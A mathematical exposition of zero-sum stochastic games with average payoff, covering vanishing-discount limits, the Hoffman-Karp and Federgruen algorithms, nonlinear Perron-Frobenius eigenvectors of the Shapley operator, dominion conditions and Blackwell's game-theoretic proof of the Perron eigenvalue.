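For each discount rate λ, Shapley's theorem gives optimal stationary strategies σ(λ) and τ(λ). Since a stationary strategy is a finite list of probabilities, any sequence of discount rates tending to 0 has a subsequence along which these pairs converge to a pair (σ, τ). Vrieze proves that σ and τ are optimal for the average payoff.

The main step is to show that the discounted payoffs of the pairs converge to the average payoff of the limit pair. The discounted payoffs of (σ(λ), τ(λ)) are the entries of Zr, where

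Z = λ(I − (1−λ)P)⁻¹

and P and r belong to that pair. Entry (s, s′) of Z is the discounted share of time that play spends in s′ after starting in s, so each row of Z adds up to 1. Multiplying out the definition gives

Z(I − (1−λ)P) = λI.

Now let λ go to 0. Then P and r converge to the matrix P₀ and the vector r₀ of the limit pair. All entries of Z lie between 0 and 1, so Z converges to some matrix Z₀, along a further subsequence if necessary. The equation becomes Z₀P₀ = Z₀, so each row of Z₀ is an invariant distribution of P₀. In an irreducible game, q is the only such distribution, so every row of Z₀ equals q. The discounted payoffs therefore converge to q·r₀, the average payoff of (σ, τ).

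The argument doesn't use the optimality of the strategies, so it applies to any convergent sequence of stationary pairs. That makes it possible to carry the optimality conditions over to the limit. For any stationary strategies σ′ and τ′, and for every λ in the sequence,

disc(σ′, τ(λ)) ≤ disc(σ(λ), τ(λ)) ≤ disc(σ(λ), τ′),

where disc is the discounted payoff at rate λ. Letting λ go to 0 in all three terms, we get

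avg(σ′, τ) ≤ avg(σ, τ) ≤ avg(σ, τ′)

for the average payoffs. Neither player can therefore gain by switching to another stationary strategy. Against a stationary opponent, some stationary strategy is a best reply among all strategies, so history-dependent strategies cannot gain anything either. Hence σ and τ are optimal, they form a Nash equilibrium, and the game has the same value g from every starting state. This value is the limit of the discounted values.

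The proof fails for the game with the leak at the step that uses the uniqueness of q. At ε = 0 the chain has two recurrent classes, and the first row of Z₀ can be any mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Vrieze shows that a limit of discounted payoffs is always a weighted average of the payoffs in the recurrent classes of the limit chain. With two classes, the weights can differ from those that determine the average payoff of the limit strategies.

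The identity q·v = q·r also bounds g for each λ. If player 2 uses his discounted-optimal strategy τ(λ), player 1's discounted payoff from any state s is at most the discounted value v(s). If she replies with a stationary strategy, her average payoff is a weighted average of her discounted payoffs, so it is at most the largest v(s). By the same argument, σ(λ) guarantees player 1 an average of at least the smallest v(s). So g lies between the smallest and the largest discounted value, and for small λ the discounted-optimal strategies are nearly optimal for the average payoff.

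### Games with transient states

The proof requires each stationary pair to have a unique invariant distribution q, but q may have zero entries. It therefore covers every unichain game, even if the recurrent class differs from one stationary pair to another. Suppose play always moves from state 2 to state 1, and leaves state 1 with a probability a that the players control and can set to 0. Both states recur if a > 0, and state 2 is transient if a = 0. In both cases q = (1/(1+a), a/(1+a)), which is continuous at a = 0.

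In his 1987 book, Vrieze describes two further classes of games from Federgruen's work in the 1970s. In one, every pair of stationary strategies gives the same number of recurrent classes, possibly more than one. In the other, either player can answer any stationary strategy of the opponent with a stationary strategy that makes the chain irreducible. Both players have optimal stationary strategies in either class of games.

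*The Complexity of Ergodic Mean-payoff Games* (Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen, 2014) treats games that have several irreducible parts and in which play reaches one of them with probability 1, whatever the players do. Each part has its own value and its own optimal stationary strategies. The payoffs before play enters a part do not affect the average, so we can replace each part with an absorbing state that pays its value. The resulting game is certain to end with a final payment, and stationary strategies are optimal in such games. Unlike in a unichain game, the value may depend on the starting state. The game with the leak is outside this class if a player can choose ε = 0, because play may then never reach the absorbing state.

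### The two-state game without discounting

In state 1 of the two-state game, a match pays 2 and always leads to state 2, while a mismatch pays nothing and leads there half the time. If both players toss a fair coin in state 1, they match half the time. The expected payoff there is 1, and play moves to state 2 with probability 3/4. The chain and the payoffs are

P with rows (1/4, 3/4) and (1/2, 1/2), and r = (1, 0).

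The invariant distribution is q = (2/5, 3/5), since 2/5 × 1/4 + 3/5 × 1/2 = 2/5. The average payoff is therefore 2/5.

To check that the coin is optimal, let z be the probability of a match in state 1 under any two stationary strategies. Play leaves state 1 with probability (1+z)/2 and state 2 with probability 1/2, so it spends a share 1/(2+z) of the time in state 1. The average payoff is

2z/(2+z),

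which rises with z. Player 1 wants to match as often as possible and player 2 as rarely as possible, as in matching pennies. Either of them can fix z at 1/2 by tossing a fair coin, and the average is then 2/5 whatever the other does. If player 1 could match every time, she would average only 2/3, although each match pays 2, because she would spend two thirds of her time in state 2.

This agrees with the discounted values found earlier, which both tend to 2/5 as λ goes to 0. The identity between discounted and average payoffs holds before the limit too. At λ = 1/2 the values are 2/3 and 2/9, and

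2/5 × 2/3 + 3/5 × 2/9 = 2/5.

At λ = 0.01 they are about 0.4048 and 0.3968, so they already enclose the average value within a gap of less than 0.01.

### Unequal prizes

The symmetry makes this example unusually easy. Suppose that a match on b pays only 1 and that everything else stays the same. Let y be the probability that player 2 picks a. If player 1 always picks a, the match probability is y and she averages 2y/(2+y). If she always picks b, it is 1 − y and she averages (1−y)/(3−y). Player 2 does best to make the two equal, which leads to y² − 7y + 2 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is y = (7 − √41)/2, or about 0.298, and the value is

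g = (9 − √41)/10 ≈ 0.2597.

The one-step games are symmetric between the players, so player 1 should also pick a with probability 0.298.

The value of this game is irrational, even though all its payoffs and transition probabilities are rational. Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen give a similar two-state example whose value is √3. Federgruen argues that, because of such games, we cannot expect an algorithm to find the exact value with finitely many additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions.

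The optimal mixture also depends on λ here. A player who cares only about the current step (λ = 1) should pick a with probability 1/3. Vrieze considers a score that combines the two criteria, δ times the discounted payoff plus 1−δ times the average payoff. In a unichain game, its value is the same combination of the discounted and average values. A player can come as close to this value as she likes by using her discounted-optimal strategy for the first N steps, for large enough N, and her average-optimal strategy from then on. This is a Markov strategy, because it depends on the step number. When the two optimal mixtures differ, as they do here, no stationary strategy guarantees the combined value, although stationary play is optimal for each criterion separately.

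### The Hoffman-Karp algorithm

Hoffman and Karp's algorithm is policy iteration for the average payoff. It improves player 2's stationary strategy, using a number g and a vector u in place of the discounted payoffs. The differences between the entries of u estimate how much better it is to start in one state than in another. Since only differences matter, the algorithm keeps u at 0 in one chosen state. In his 1987 book, Vrieze describes the steps as follows:

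1. Start with any u, for example 0 everywhere.
2. In each state, find an optimal mixture for player 2 in the one-step game with the entries r(s, i, j) + Σ p(s′ | s, i, j) u(s′). Together these mixtures form a stationary strategy τ.
3. Work out player 1's best reply to τ. This is a one-player problem, and its solution is the number g and the new vector u that satisfy g + u(s) = max over i of [ r(s, i, τ) + Σ p(s′ | s, i, τ) u(s′) ] in every state.
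4. Go back to step 2 with the new u.

The number g in step 3 is the highest average payoff player 1 can get against τ, so it is an upper bound on the value of the game.

In the version with unequal prizes, set u(2) = 0. The equation for state 2 then gives u(1) = 2g, and the one-step game in state 1 has the rows (2, g) and (g, 1). Player 2's optimal probability of picking a is y = (1−g)/(3−2g). Starting from u = 0, the algorithm produces these numbers:

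| Round | y | Player 1 averages with a | Player 1 averages with b | New g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33333 | 0.28571 | 0.25000 | 0.28571 |
| 2 | 0.29412 | 0.25641 | 0.26087 | 0.26087 |
| 3 | 0.29825 | 0.25954 | 0.25974 | 0.25974 |
| 4 | 0.29843 | 0.25968 | 0.25969 | 0.25969 |

After four rounds, the bound exceeds the true value by about 0.000002.

The bound can never rise. Suppose the current strategy is τ, with its g and u, and step 2 now produces τ′. Since τ′ is optimal in the one-step games built on u, it does at least as well there as τ. Whatever player 1 does in state s, her payoff plus the expected next u is therefore at most g + u(s) on average. Let q′ and r′ be the invariant distribution and the payoffs when she makes her best stationary reply to τ′. Multiplying the inequality for each state by q′(s) and adding up gives

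q′·r′ + q′·u ≤ g + q′·u,

so the new average payoff q′·r′ is at most g. If τ′ improves on τ in even one state, the inequality is strict there, and the bound falls, because q′ gives every state a positive weight. This uses the full strength of irreducibility. If the state in question were transient, q′ would give it weight 0, and the bound might not move.

Hoffman and Karp proved that g and u converge. Their limits satisfy the ergodic equation T(u) = g + u, and optimal mixtures in the one-step games built on the limit u are optimal stationary strategies for both players.

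### Value iteration without discounting

Each iteration of the Hoffman-Karp algorithm requires solving a one-player game, which involves as many equations as there are states. Federgruen's successive approximation methods avoid this by using value iteration. The value estimates grow without limit, so his methods track how much they rise per iteration.

Suppose that T raises the guess x by at least m in every state. If player 1 uses optimal mixtures of the one-step games built on x, then after every history that ends in state s

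E[payoff now + x(next state)] ≥ x(s) + m.

Added up over n steps, the intermediate x's cancel, and her expected total is at least nm minus a constant. She is therefore sure of an average of at least m. In the same way, if T raises x by at most m′ in every state, player 2 can hold her to m′. The smallest and the largest rise in a round thus enclose the value. For the original two-state game, starting from 0:

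| Round | x(1) | x(2) | Smallest rise | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0000 | 0 | 0 | 1.0000 |
| 2 | 1.2500 | 0.5000 | 0.2500 | 0.5000 |
| 3 | 1.6875 | 0.8750 | 0.3750 | 0.4375 |
| 4 | 2.0781 | 1.2813 | 0.3906 | 0.4063 |
| 5 | 2.4805 | 1.6797 | 0.3984 | 0.4023 |

The gap between the two bounds shrinks to a quarter of its size in every round. Here T contracts differences between states, although it doesn't contract distances between guesses. If x(1) − x(2) is d before a round, it is 1 − d/4 afterwards, so it converges to 4/5.

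Periodic chains can prevent this. If play always alternates between a state that pays 4 and a state that pays 0, the rises are 4 and 0 in one round and 0 and 4 in the next, forever, although the average payoff is 2. Federgruen changes the game so that at every step play stays where it is with some fixed probability and otherwise moves as before. For any stationary pair, this replaces P with a mixture of P and the identity matrix. The invariant distribution, the average payoffs and the optimal stationary strategies stay the same. With a staying probability of 1/2, the guesses in the alternating example are (4, 0) after one round and (6, 2) after two, so both rises in the second round are 2. Federgruen proves that, with this change, the bounds converge to the value at a geometric rate in every unichain game.

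His other method applies whenever both players have optimal stationary strategies and the value doesn't depend on the starting state. It discounts each round at an interest rate that falls towards 0, for example 1/n in round n. It is slower, and Federgruen's error bound for it falls at best like (log n)/n.

Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen show that, in the worst case, value iteration on an irreducible game needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to the time player 1 needs, on average, to get from one state to another. With n states and a smallest positive transition probability of δ, that time is at most n/δⁿ, or 10,240 steps for ten states and δ = 1/2. They also prove an exponential bound on the number of rounds for a variant of the Hoffman-Karp algorithm. In some irreducible games, every nearly optimal stationary strategy plays some action with a positive probability that is exponentially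 small in the size of the game.

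## Stationary optimal play as a positive eigenvector

If the Shapley operator T raises a guess x by at least m and at most m′ in every state, the average payoff g lies between m and m′. If T raises a guess u by the same amount everywhere, the two bounds coincide and give the value exactly. Such a guess solves the ergodic equation

T(u) = g + u,

where g is one number and the bias vector u has one entry per state. Hoffman and Karp's algorithm produces a solution for every irreducible game. Many other games have a solution too, and some have none. To tell them apart, we can rewrite the equation as an eigenvector problem and extend the Perron-Frobenius theorem to it.

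### Two properties of the Shapley operator

In a game that never ends, T has two properties that follow directly from those of matrix games.

- T is monotone: if x ≤ y in every state, then T(x) ≤ T(y). Raising the guesses raises the entries of the one-step games, and that never lowers their values.
- T commutes with adding a constant: T(x + c) = T(x) + c. This is the property that ruled out a contraction.

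Together they imply that applying T to two guesses x and y never increases the spread of their difference, which is its largest entry minus its smallest. Let a and b be the smallest and largest entries of x − y. Then y + a ≤ x ≤ y + b, and applying T gives T(y) + a ≤ T(x) ≤ T(y) + b. So the entries of T(x) − T(y) also lie between a and b.

*An Accretive Operator Approach to Ergodic Problems for Zero-Sum Games* (Hochart, 2016) points out that every map with these two properties is the Shapley operator of some zero-sum game, although the game may need infinitely many actions.

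### From sums to products

Let exp and log act on vectors entry by entry, and for a vector v with positive entries define

f(v) = exp(T(log v)).

Monotonicity of T means that f preserves order. Adding a constant to log v is the same as multiplying v by a positive number, so f(cv) = c f(v) for every c > 0. The map v → Av has the same two properties if A is a nonnegative matrix without a zero row. For this reason Gaubert and Gunawardena, in *The Perron-Frobenius Theorem for Homogeneous, Monotone Functions*, treat maps like f as a generalisation of nonnegative matrices. (Such maps are also the natural operators of games in which payoffs multiply from step to step.)

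If we set v = exp(u), the ergodic equation becomes

f(v) = e^g v.

A solution is therefore an eigenvector of f with strictly positive entries, and the average payoff is the logarithm of its eigenvalue.

For the two-state game, where T(x) = ( 1 + x(1)/4 + 3x(2)/4, (x(1) + x(2))/2 ), the corresponding f is

f(v)(1) = e · v(1)^(1/4) · v(2)^(3/4)

f(v)(2) = v(1)^(1/2) · v(2)^(1/2).

The solution is u = (4/5, 0) and g = 2/5, since T(u) = (6/5, 2/5). In the other notation, v = (e^0.8, 1), or about (2.226, 1), and f multiplies both entries by e^0.4, or about 1.492. In value iteration, the gap between the guesses for the two states converged to the bias, 4/5. In a long game, starting in state 1 is worth about 4/5 more in total than starting in state 2.

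### Why a solution makes stationary play optimal

Suppose (g, u) solves the ergodic equation, and let player 1 use in each state s an optimal mixture of the one-step game built on u. Whatever player 2 does after a history that ends in s,

E[payoff now + u(next state)] ≥ g + u(s).

As in the proof of the bounds for value iteration, adding up over the first k steps gives

E[total of the first k payoffs] ≥ kg + u(starting state) − E[u(state at step k+1)].

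Let D be the spread of u. Player 1's stationary strategy guarantees her an expected average of at least g − D/k over k steps, from every starting state and against every history-dependent strategy. By the same argument, player 2's stationary strategy holds her to at most g + D/k. Both bounds tend to g as k grows, so g is the value from every state and both stationary strategies are optimal. They therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

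Neither player needs to know k. Hochart (2018), in *An Accretive Operator Approach to Ergodic Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, calls strategies with this property uniformly optimal and proves a version for infinite action sets, where the players may have only ε-optimal mixtures. In the two-state game, D is 4/5, so tossing a fair coin in state 1 guarantees player 1 an expected average of at least 0.392 over any 100 steps. Weighting the inequalities with discount weights instead guarantees a discounted payoff of at least g − λD. At λ = 0.01 this bound is also 0.392, and the discounted values, 0.4048 and 0.3968, are within 0.008 of 2/5.

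This also makes g unique, because a game has only one value. The vector u is not unique, since adding a constant to every entry gives another solution.

### Two small cases outside the unichain class

Suppose player 1 is alone, and at each step she may stay where she is or switch to the other state. State 1 pays 0 and state 2 pays 1. If she always stays, both states are absorbing, so the game is not unichain and the vanishing-discount proof doesn't cover it. But the operator is

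T(x) = ( max(x(1), x(2)), 1 + max(x(1), x(2)) ),

and u = (0, 1) gives T(u) = (1, 2) = 1 + u. So g = 1. The optimal action in each one-step game leads to state 2, and the bias records the one unit that she loses by starting in state 1. The eigenvector is (1, e), with eigenvalue e.

If we remove her choice so that both states are absorbing, then T(x) = (x(1), 1 + x(2)). The ergodic equation has no solution, because it requires g = 0 in state 1 and g = 1 in state 2. Yet each player's only strategy is stationary and optimal. A solution is therefore sufficient but not necessary for optimal stationary strategies to exist. A solution exists only if the value is the same from every state. When the value depends on the state, an exact test for stationary optimal strategies needs more than one equation per state.

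### Eigenvectors with zeros

The quickest way to find an eigenvector of f is to use Brouwer's theorem, which says that a continuous map from a simplex to itself has a fixed point. Gaubert and Gunawardena note that f always extends continuously to vectors with some zero entries. We can therefore take the simplex of nonnegative vectors whose entries add up to 1, and map each v to f(v), rescaled so that its entries add up to 1. A fixed point of this map is an eigenvector of f. If f(v) = 0 for some v, we can't rescale, but v is already an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.

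This eigenvector may have zero entries, and then it is useless for the game, because log 0 is −∞ and the guess used in a one-step game must be finite. With the two absorbing states, f(v) = (v(1), e·v(2)). Its eigenvectors are the multiples of (1, 0), with eigenvalue 1, and of (0, 1), with eigenvalue e. Each describes only one starting state.

An eigenvector can have zeros even when the value is the same in every state. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has only multiples of (1, 0) as eigenvectors. Its operator, T(x) = (log(e^x(1) + e^x(2)), x(2)), describes a one-player game. In state 1 the player chooses a probability p of staying, receives the entropy −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p), and otherwise moves to state 2, which is absorbing and has payoff 0. Her best total over k steps is log(k+1) from state 1 and 0 from state 2. Her average tends to 0 from both states, but the difference between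 the totals grows without bound, so no finite bias can describe it.

### Bounded orbits

Hilbert's projective metric measures the distance between two positive vectors, ignoring their lengths. The distance between v and w is the largest entry of log v − log w minus the smallest, so multiples of the same vector are at distance 0. If the entries of a vector add up to 1 and one of them approaches 0, its distance from (1, …, 1) grows without limit. So if a set of such vectors is bounded in this metric, their entries cannot get arbitrarily close to 0.

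Since T never increases spreads, f never increases Hilbert distances. It need not shrink them, so the contraction theorem that settled the discounted case does not apply. Gaubert and Gunawardena prove that f has a positive eigenvector if and only if its orbits, the sequences v, f(v), f(f(v)) and so on, are bounded in Hilbert's metric. This is a special case of a theorem of Nussbaum. Checking one orbit is enough, because any two orbits stay within their initial distance of each other.

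Applying T k times to 0 gives T^k(0), which lists the values of the k-step game with total payoff. Its spread is the difference in value between the best and worst starting states. By the theorem, the ergodic equation has a solution exactly when this spread stays bounded as k grows. In the two-state game the spread is never more than 1 and tends to 4/5, and in the game of staying or switching it is exactly 1. It grows without bound in the game with two absorbing states that pay 0 and 1, where it is k, and in the entropy game, where it is log(k+1).

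One direction is immediate. If T(u) = g + u, then T^k(u) = kg + u, which always has the spread of u. For the other direction, suppose that the spread of T^k(0) never exceeds a number B, and let top(k) and bottom(k) be its largest and smallest entries. Since T^l(0) ≤ top(l), applying T another k times gives

top(k + l) ≤ top(k) + top(l).

For such a sequence, top(k)/k converges to its infimum, so the limit is at most top(k)/k for every k. Similarly, bottom(k)/k converges to a limit that is at least bottom(k)/k for every k. The two limits are the same number g, because top(k) and bottom(k) differ by at most B. So bottom(k) ≤ kg ≤ top(k), and every entry of T^k(0) − kg lies between −B and B.

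Let S(x) = T(x) − g. The vectors S^k(0) stay bounded, so they have a finite lower limit in each state. Let w be the vector of these lower limits. Because S is monotone and continuous, S(w) ≤ w, so the sequence S^k(w) is decreasing. It is also bounded, because it stays within a fixed distance of S^k(0), so it converges to some u. By continuity, S(u) = u, which is the ergodic equation.

### Arrows between states

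To use this theorem, we need a way to tell whether the spread stays bounded. Gaubert and Gunawardena draw a graph with an arrow from s to s′ if T(x)(s) grows without limit when x(s′) alone does. In a finite game, this happens when player 1 has a mixed action in s that leads to s′ with positive probability whatever player 2 does. If the arrows lead from every state to every other, possibly through intermediate states, f has a positive eigenvector.

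To see why, suppose no payoff exceeds M in absolute value, and let x be T^k(0) minus its smallest entry, so that x ≥ 0 and some entry is 0. T raises no entry of x by more than M, since T(0) ≤ M and T never enlarges the largest difference. If player 1 can force a move from s to s′ with probability δ, then

δx(s′) − M ≤ T(x)(s) ≤ x(s) + M,

so x(s′) ≤ (x(s) + 2M)/δ. Starting from the state where x is 0 and following the arrows, we get a bound on every entry that doesn't depend on k.

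For a nonnegative matrix, the graph is the usual one, and the result contains the existence part of the Perron-Frobenius theorem. For games, the result does not cover some irreducible cases. Suppose that in state 1 player 2 chooses whether play goes to state 2 or state 3. From state 2 play goes to state 1 or 3 with equal probability, and from state 3 it goes to state 1 or 2 with equal probability. The game is irreducible, but no arrow leaves state 1, because player 1 can force neither a move to state 2 nor a move to state 3.

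She can be sure of reaching one of the two, and Gaubert and Gunawardena's stronger condition accounts for this by using sets of states instead of single states. A dominion of a player is a nonempty set of states in which that player can keep play for ever, whatever the other does. The set of all states is always a dominion of both players. In a finite game, a smaller set is a dominion of player 2 if in each of its states he has an action that keeps play inside the set against every action of player 1. Randomising doesn't help him, since every action he uses with positive probability must keep play inside.

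In these terms, their condition is that player 2 has no dominion except the set of all states. It holds in every irreducible game, because a smaller dominion would give a pair of stationary strategies under which play never leaves it. By symmetry, it is also enough that player 1 has no smaller dominion. One can check the condition quickly by merging states that arrows connect in both directions, redrawing the arrows between the merged groups, and repeating until nothing changes.

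### Games without payoffs

Unichain games show that even this condition is stronger than necessary. If play always ends up in the same absorbing state, that state by itself is a dominion of both players, but the ergodic equation still has a solution.

A third condition of Gaubert and Gunawardena covers such games. It uses the recession map

T̂(x) = limit of T(ρx)/ρ as ρ goes to infinity.

Dividing by ρ makes the payoffs vanish, so T̂ is the Shapley operator of the game with the same transitions and no payoffs. Constant vectors are always fixed points of T̂. If T̂ has no other fixed points, then T(u) = g + u has a solution.

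Akian, Gaubert and Hochart (2014), in *Ergodicity Conditions for Zero-Sum Games*, explain what the other fixed points mean. If T̂(h) = h, we can pay player 1 h(s) at every step in state s and nothing else. The operator is then h + T̂(x), so T^k(0) = kh, and the average payoff from s is h(s). Conversely, the vector of average payoffs is a fixed point of T̂ for any choice of payoffs. So the fixed points of T̂ are exactly the average payoff vectors that some choice of payoffs produces on the given transitions. If T̂ has only constant fixed points, no payoffs can make the value depend on the starting state.

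In their model, one player moves second in each state and sees the other's action. The results also hold when the players move simultaneously, because by the minimax theorem T stays the same if player 2 announces his mixture first.

### Disjoint dominions

For finite games, the condition on T̂ has an equivalent form that refers only to where play can go. T̂ has only constant fixed points exactly when the players have no disjoint dominions, that is, when every dominion of player 1 shares a state with every dominion of player 2. Akian, Gaubert and Hochart proved this in 2014 for bounded payoffs. Akian, Gaubert and Hochart (2018), in *A Game Theory Approach to the Existence and Uniqueness of Nonlinear Perron-Frobenius*, extended the criterion to every order-preserving map that scales like a linear one, with a game that they construct from the map's behaviour for very large and very small entries.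 They show that the absence of disjoint dominions is equivalent to each of the following:

- The equation has a solution after any change of payoffs that depends only on the state.
- Every map of the same kind whose values stay within a fixed Hilbert distance of those of f has a positive eigenvector.

To see that the condition is necessary, suppose I is a dominion of player 2, J is a dominion of player 1, and they have no state in common. Add more than 2M to player 1's payoff at every step in J. If play starts in J, she can keep it there and average more than M. If it starts in I, player 2 can keep it there and hold her average to at most M. The value now depends on the starting state, so the equation has no solution.

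For the other direction, suppose the equation has no solution. Then the spread of T^k(0) is unbounded. Along a suitable sequence of k's, the entries of T^k(0) separate into groups that drift apart. Let I be the set of states whose entries stay within a bounded distance of the smallest entry, and J the set of those that stay within a bounded distance of the largest. I and J are disjoint because the spread tends to infinity along this sequence.

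I is a dominion of player 2. If it were not, there would be a state s in I where player 1 has a mixture that leaves I with probability at least some δ > 0, whatever player 2 does. The entries of T^k(0) outside I exceed the smallest entry by an amount that tends to infinity, so T would raise the entry of s by an unbounded amount. But T raises no entry of T^k(0) by more than M. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that J is a dominion of player 1.

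The players in a unichain game cannot have disjoint dominions. If they did, each could use a stationary strategy that keeps play in their own set, and the resulting chain would have a recurrent class in each. When neither player has a choice, the condition holds if and only if the Markov chain has one recurrent class. In the game of staying or switching, player 2 cannot keep play in either state, so his only dominion is the set of both states, and the equation has a solution whatever the payoffs in the two states. In the game with two absorbing states, those states are disjoint dominions, so the condition fails.

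### A game that passes only the last test

Akian, Gaubert and Hochart (2018) give a three-state example in which both players have small dominions but the dominions overlap. Where the table lists two next states, each has probability 1/2.

| State | Who chooses | Option | Payoff to player 1 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | player 2 | A | 0 | 1 or 2 |
| 1 | player 2 | B | −1 | 1 or 3 |
| 2 | player 2 | A | 1 | 1 or 3 |
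| 2 | player 2 | B | lets player 1 choose C or D | – |
| 2 | player 1 | C | 0 | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | player 1 | D | −3 | 3 |
| 3 | player 1 | A | 1 | 1 or 3 |
| 3 | player 1 | B | b | 3 |

Player 1 can stay in state 3 forever, so {3} is one of her dominions. Player 2 can keep play in {1, 3} by always choosing B in state 1. Neither player has any other dominion apart from the set of all states. The two sets share state 3, so the ergodic equation has a solution for all payoffs. The game is not unichain, since play can circulate forever between states 1 and 2 or stay in state 3.

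If b = 1, the solution is g = 1 and u = (0, 2, 6). From state 2, player 1 loses 3 once to reach the state where she receives 1 at every step. If b = 0, then g = 0, and u = (0, 0, c) is a solution for every c from 2 to 3. The paper's formula has b = 1, but the solutions it lists, (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 3), are for b = 0.

### When payoffs decide

If the players do have disjoint dominions, the equation may still have a solution for particular payoffs. Hochart's 2018 paper gives a two-state example. Player 1 controls state 1 and player 2 controls state 2, and each may stay or switch. State 1 pays a and state 2 pays b, so

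T(x) = ( a + max(x(1), x(2)), b + min(x(1), x(2)) ).

If a < b, both players want to leave the state they control, so play alternates between the two states, with g = (a + b)/2 and u(2) − u(1) = (b − a)/2. If a > b, both want to stay. The value is then a starting from state 1 and b starting from state 2, and the equation has no solution. If a = b, the solutions are all u with u(1) ≥ u(2).

Hochart cites a 1973 result of Bather that, in one-player games, the equation is solvable whenever the player can get from each state to every other with positive probability. The example shows that this result does not carry over directly to two-player games. Some pair of strategies connects the two states in both directions, but neither player can make the other cooperate.

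Whether a set of states is a dominion also doesn't depend on the payoffs for staying in it. In a four-state game in the 2014 paper, player 2 can keep the game in state 1 forever and player 1 can keep it in state 4 forever, but each loses 2 at every step by doing so. These are disjoint dominions, but neither player wants to use theirs, and the equation has the solution g = 1/3 and u = (4/3, 0, 2/3, 4). If the payoffs in the four states were instead 0, 0, 1/2 and 1, with the same transitions, the average payoffs starting from those states would be the same four numbers.

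With finitely many actions, the criterion depends only on which transitions have positive probability, not on the sizes of those probabilities. Hochart shows that this can fail with infinitely many actions and unbounded payoffs. In state 1, player 1 chooses the probability p > 0 of switching to state 2, for a payoff of 2(1−p) + log p. Player 2 has the mirror image of this choice in state 2. Each player can stay put with probability as close to 1 as they like, but the payoff becomes arbitrarily bad for them as p goes to 0. If the payoffs were 0, the operator would be the same as in the previous two-state example with a = b = 0, where a small change in payoffs can destroy the solution. Here the equation remains solvable after every state-dependent change of payoffs. With the original payoffs, both players switch with probability 1/e, g = 0, and u(1) − u(2) = e − 2, or about 0.718.

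### How many bias vectors there are

A positive matrix has only one positive eigenvector up to scaling, but f may have many, even up to scaling and even if the graph has an arrow between every pair of states. In one of Gaubert and Gunawardena's examples, translated into a game, a single player may stay in her state for free or pay log 2 to switch to the other. Then g = 0, and every u whose two entries differ by at most log 2 is a solution. Each gives optimal stationary strategies, because the proof of optimality works for any solution.

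In an irreducible game, u is unique up to an additive constant. Suppose u and w are both solutions. Let player 1 use her optimal mixtures for u and player 2 his optimal mixtures for w, and let P be the resulting transition matrix. Subtracting the inequalities for the two players gives P(u − w) ≥ u − w. In a state where u − w is largest, the average of u − w over the next states is at least that maximum, so u − w must equal the maximum in every state that can come next. Because P is irreducible, u − w is the same everywhere.

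Outside this class, Akian, Gaubert and Hochart's 2018 criterion for uniqueness again uses disjoint dominions, but in a game that depends only on how T behaves near u. In the three-state example with b = 0 and u = (0, 0, 2), player 2 is indifferent between his options in state 1, and player 1 between hers in state 3. Using only optimal options, player 2 can therefore keep play in {1, 2}, and player 1 can keep it in {3}. These sets are disjoint, which is why u(3) can change while the other two entries stay fixed. Such ties are exceptional. Hochart proved in 2016 that if the equation is solvable for all state-dependent payoffs, then u is unique up to a constant for all such payoffs outside a negligible set.

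### Testing for disjoint dominions

To find disjoint dominions, we can go through the sets of states one by one. For each set I, we check whether player 2 has a safe action in every state of I. If so, we look for a dominion of player 1 by starting with all the states outside I and repeatedly removing any from which she cannot be sure of staying among those that remain. When no more can be removed, any remaining states form a dominion of player 1. If none remain, she has no dominion outside I.

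Checking each set takes little time, but n states have 2^n subsets, which is about a million for 20 states and about 10^15 for 50. Akian, Gaubert and Hochart's 2014 bound on the time for the whole search is proportional to 2^n n² m², where m is the largest number of actions a player has in any state. For a fixed number of states, the time is therefore polynomial in the number of actions.

A much faster method probably does not exist, because deciding whether a game passes the test is coNP-complete. A pair of disjoint dominions is a short proof that a game fails, so deciding whether a game fails is in NP. The 2014 paper shows that this problem is NP-complete, using a 2004 result of Yang and Zhao about Boolean functions built from AND and OR. For one-player games, a polynomial-time test exists. Gaubert and Gunawardena's merging procedure also takes only polynomially many steps for two players,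 but it rejects games like the three-state example, in which both players have small dominions that overlap.

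## Games whose value is a Perron eigenvalue

A positive eigenvector of a game's operator gives both players optimal stationary strategies. In 1961 David Blackwell did the reverse and used matrix games to find eigenvectors. The main result of his paper *Minimax and irreducible matrices*, according to the abstract reprinted in Celebratio Mathematica, is that if A is an irreducible nonnegative matrix and I is the identity matrix, the game A − tI has value 0 for exactly one number t. This t is the Perron eigenvalue of A. Each player has only one optimal strategy in that game, and the two strategies are the left and right eigenvectors of A for t. The Perron-Frobenius theorem therefore follows from the minimax theorem.

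### From a fair game to an eigenvector

In the game A − tI, player 1 pays a fine of t whenever both players pick the same number. If A has at least two rows, then every column has a positive entry because A is irreducible. Player 1 can therefore get a positive expected payoff against every column by choosing all rows with equal probability, so val[A] > 0. If t exceeds every row sum of A, player 2 can make player 1's expected payoff negative in every row by choosing all columns with equal probability, so val[A − tI] < 0. The value changes by at most d when t changes by d, so it is 0 at some t > 0.

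Let y be an optimal strategy for player 2 at this t. Every row has payoff at most 0 against y, so Ay ≤ ty. If y(i) = 0, row i gives Σ A(i, j) y(j) ≤ 0, so A(i, j) = 0 for every j with y(j) > 0. Then no arrow would go from an index where y is zero to one where y is positive, which contradicts irreducibility. So every entry of y is positive.

Now let x be optimal for player 1. It earns at least 0 in every column and exactly 0 on average against y. Since y gives every column positive weight, x must earn exactly 0 in each of them (this property is known as complementary slackness), so xA = tx. If x(j) = 0, no arrow leads to j from any index that x uses, which again contradicts irreducibility. So x is positive too, and the slackness argument with the roles reversed gives

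Ay = ty.

Player 2's optimal strategy y is unique. If z is another optimal strategy, subtracting from y the largest multiple of z that leaves no negative entries gives a vector that still solves the eigenvector equation and has a zero entry. This vector must be zero, because otherwise it would scale to an optimal strategy with a zero entry, which is impossible. Raising t by d lowers the payoff of each row i against y by d·y(i), so the value is negative for larger t. The same argument with x shows that the value is positive for smaller t. Finally, if Az = μz for some other eigenvalue μ, then |μ||z| ≤ A|z|, where |z| is the vector of absolute values. Multiplying by x from the left gives |μ| ≤ t.

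### A two-by-two example

Let A have the rows (0, 1) and (4, 0). The game A − tI has the rows (−t, 1) and (4, −t), and the formula for two-by-two games gives

val[A − tI] = (4 − t²) / (5 + 2t).

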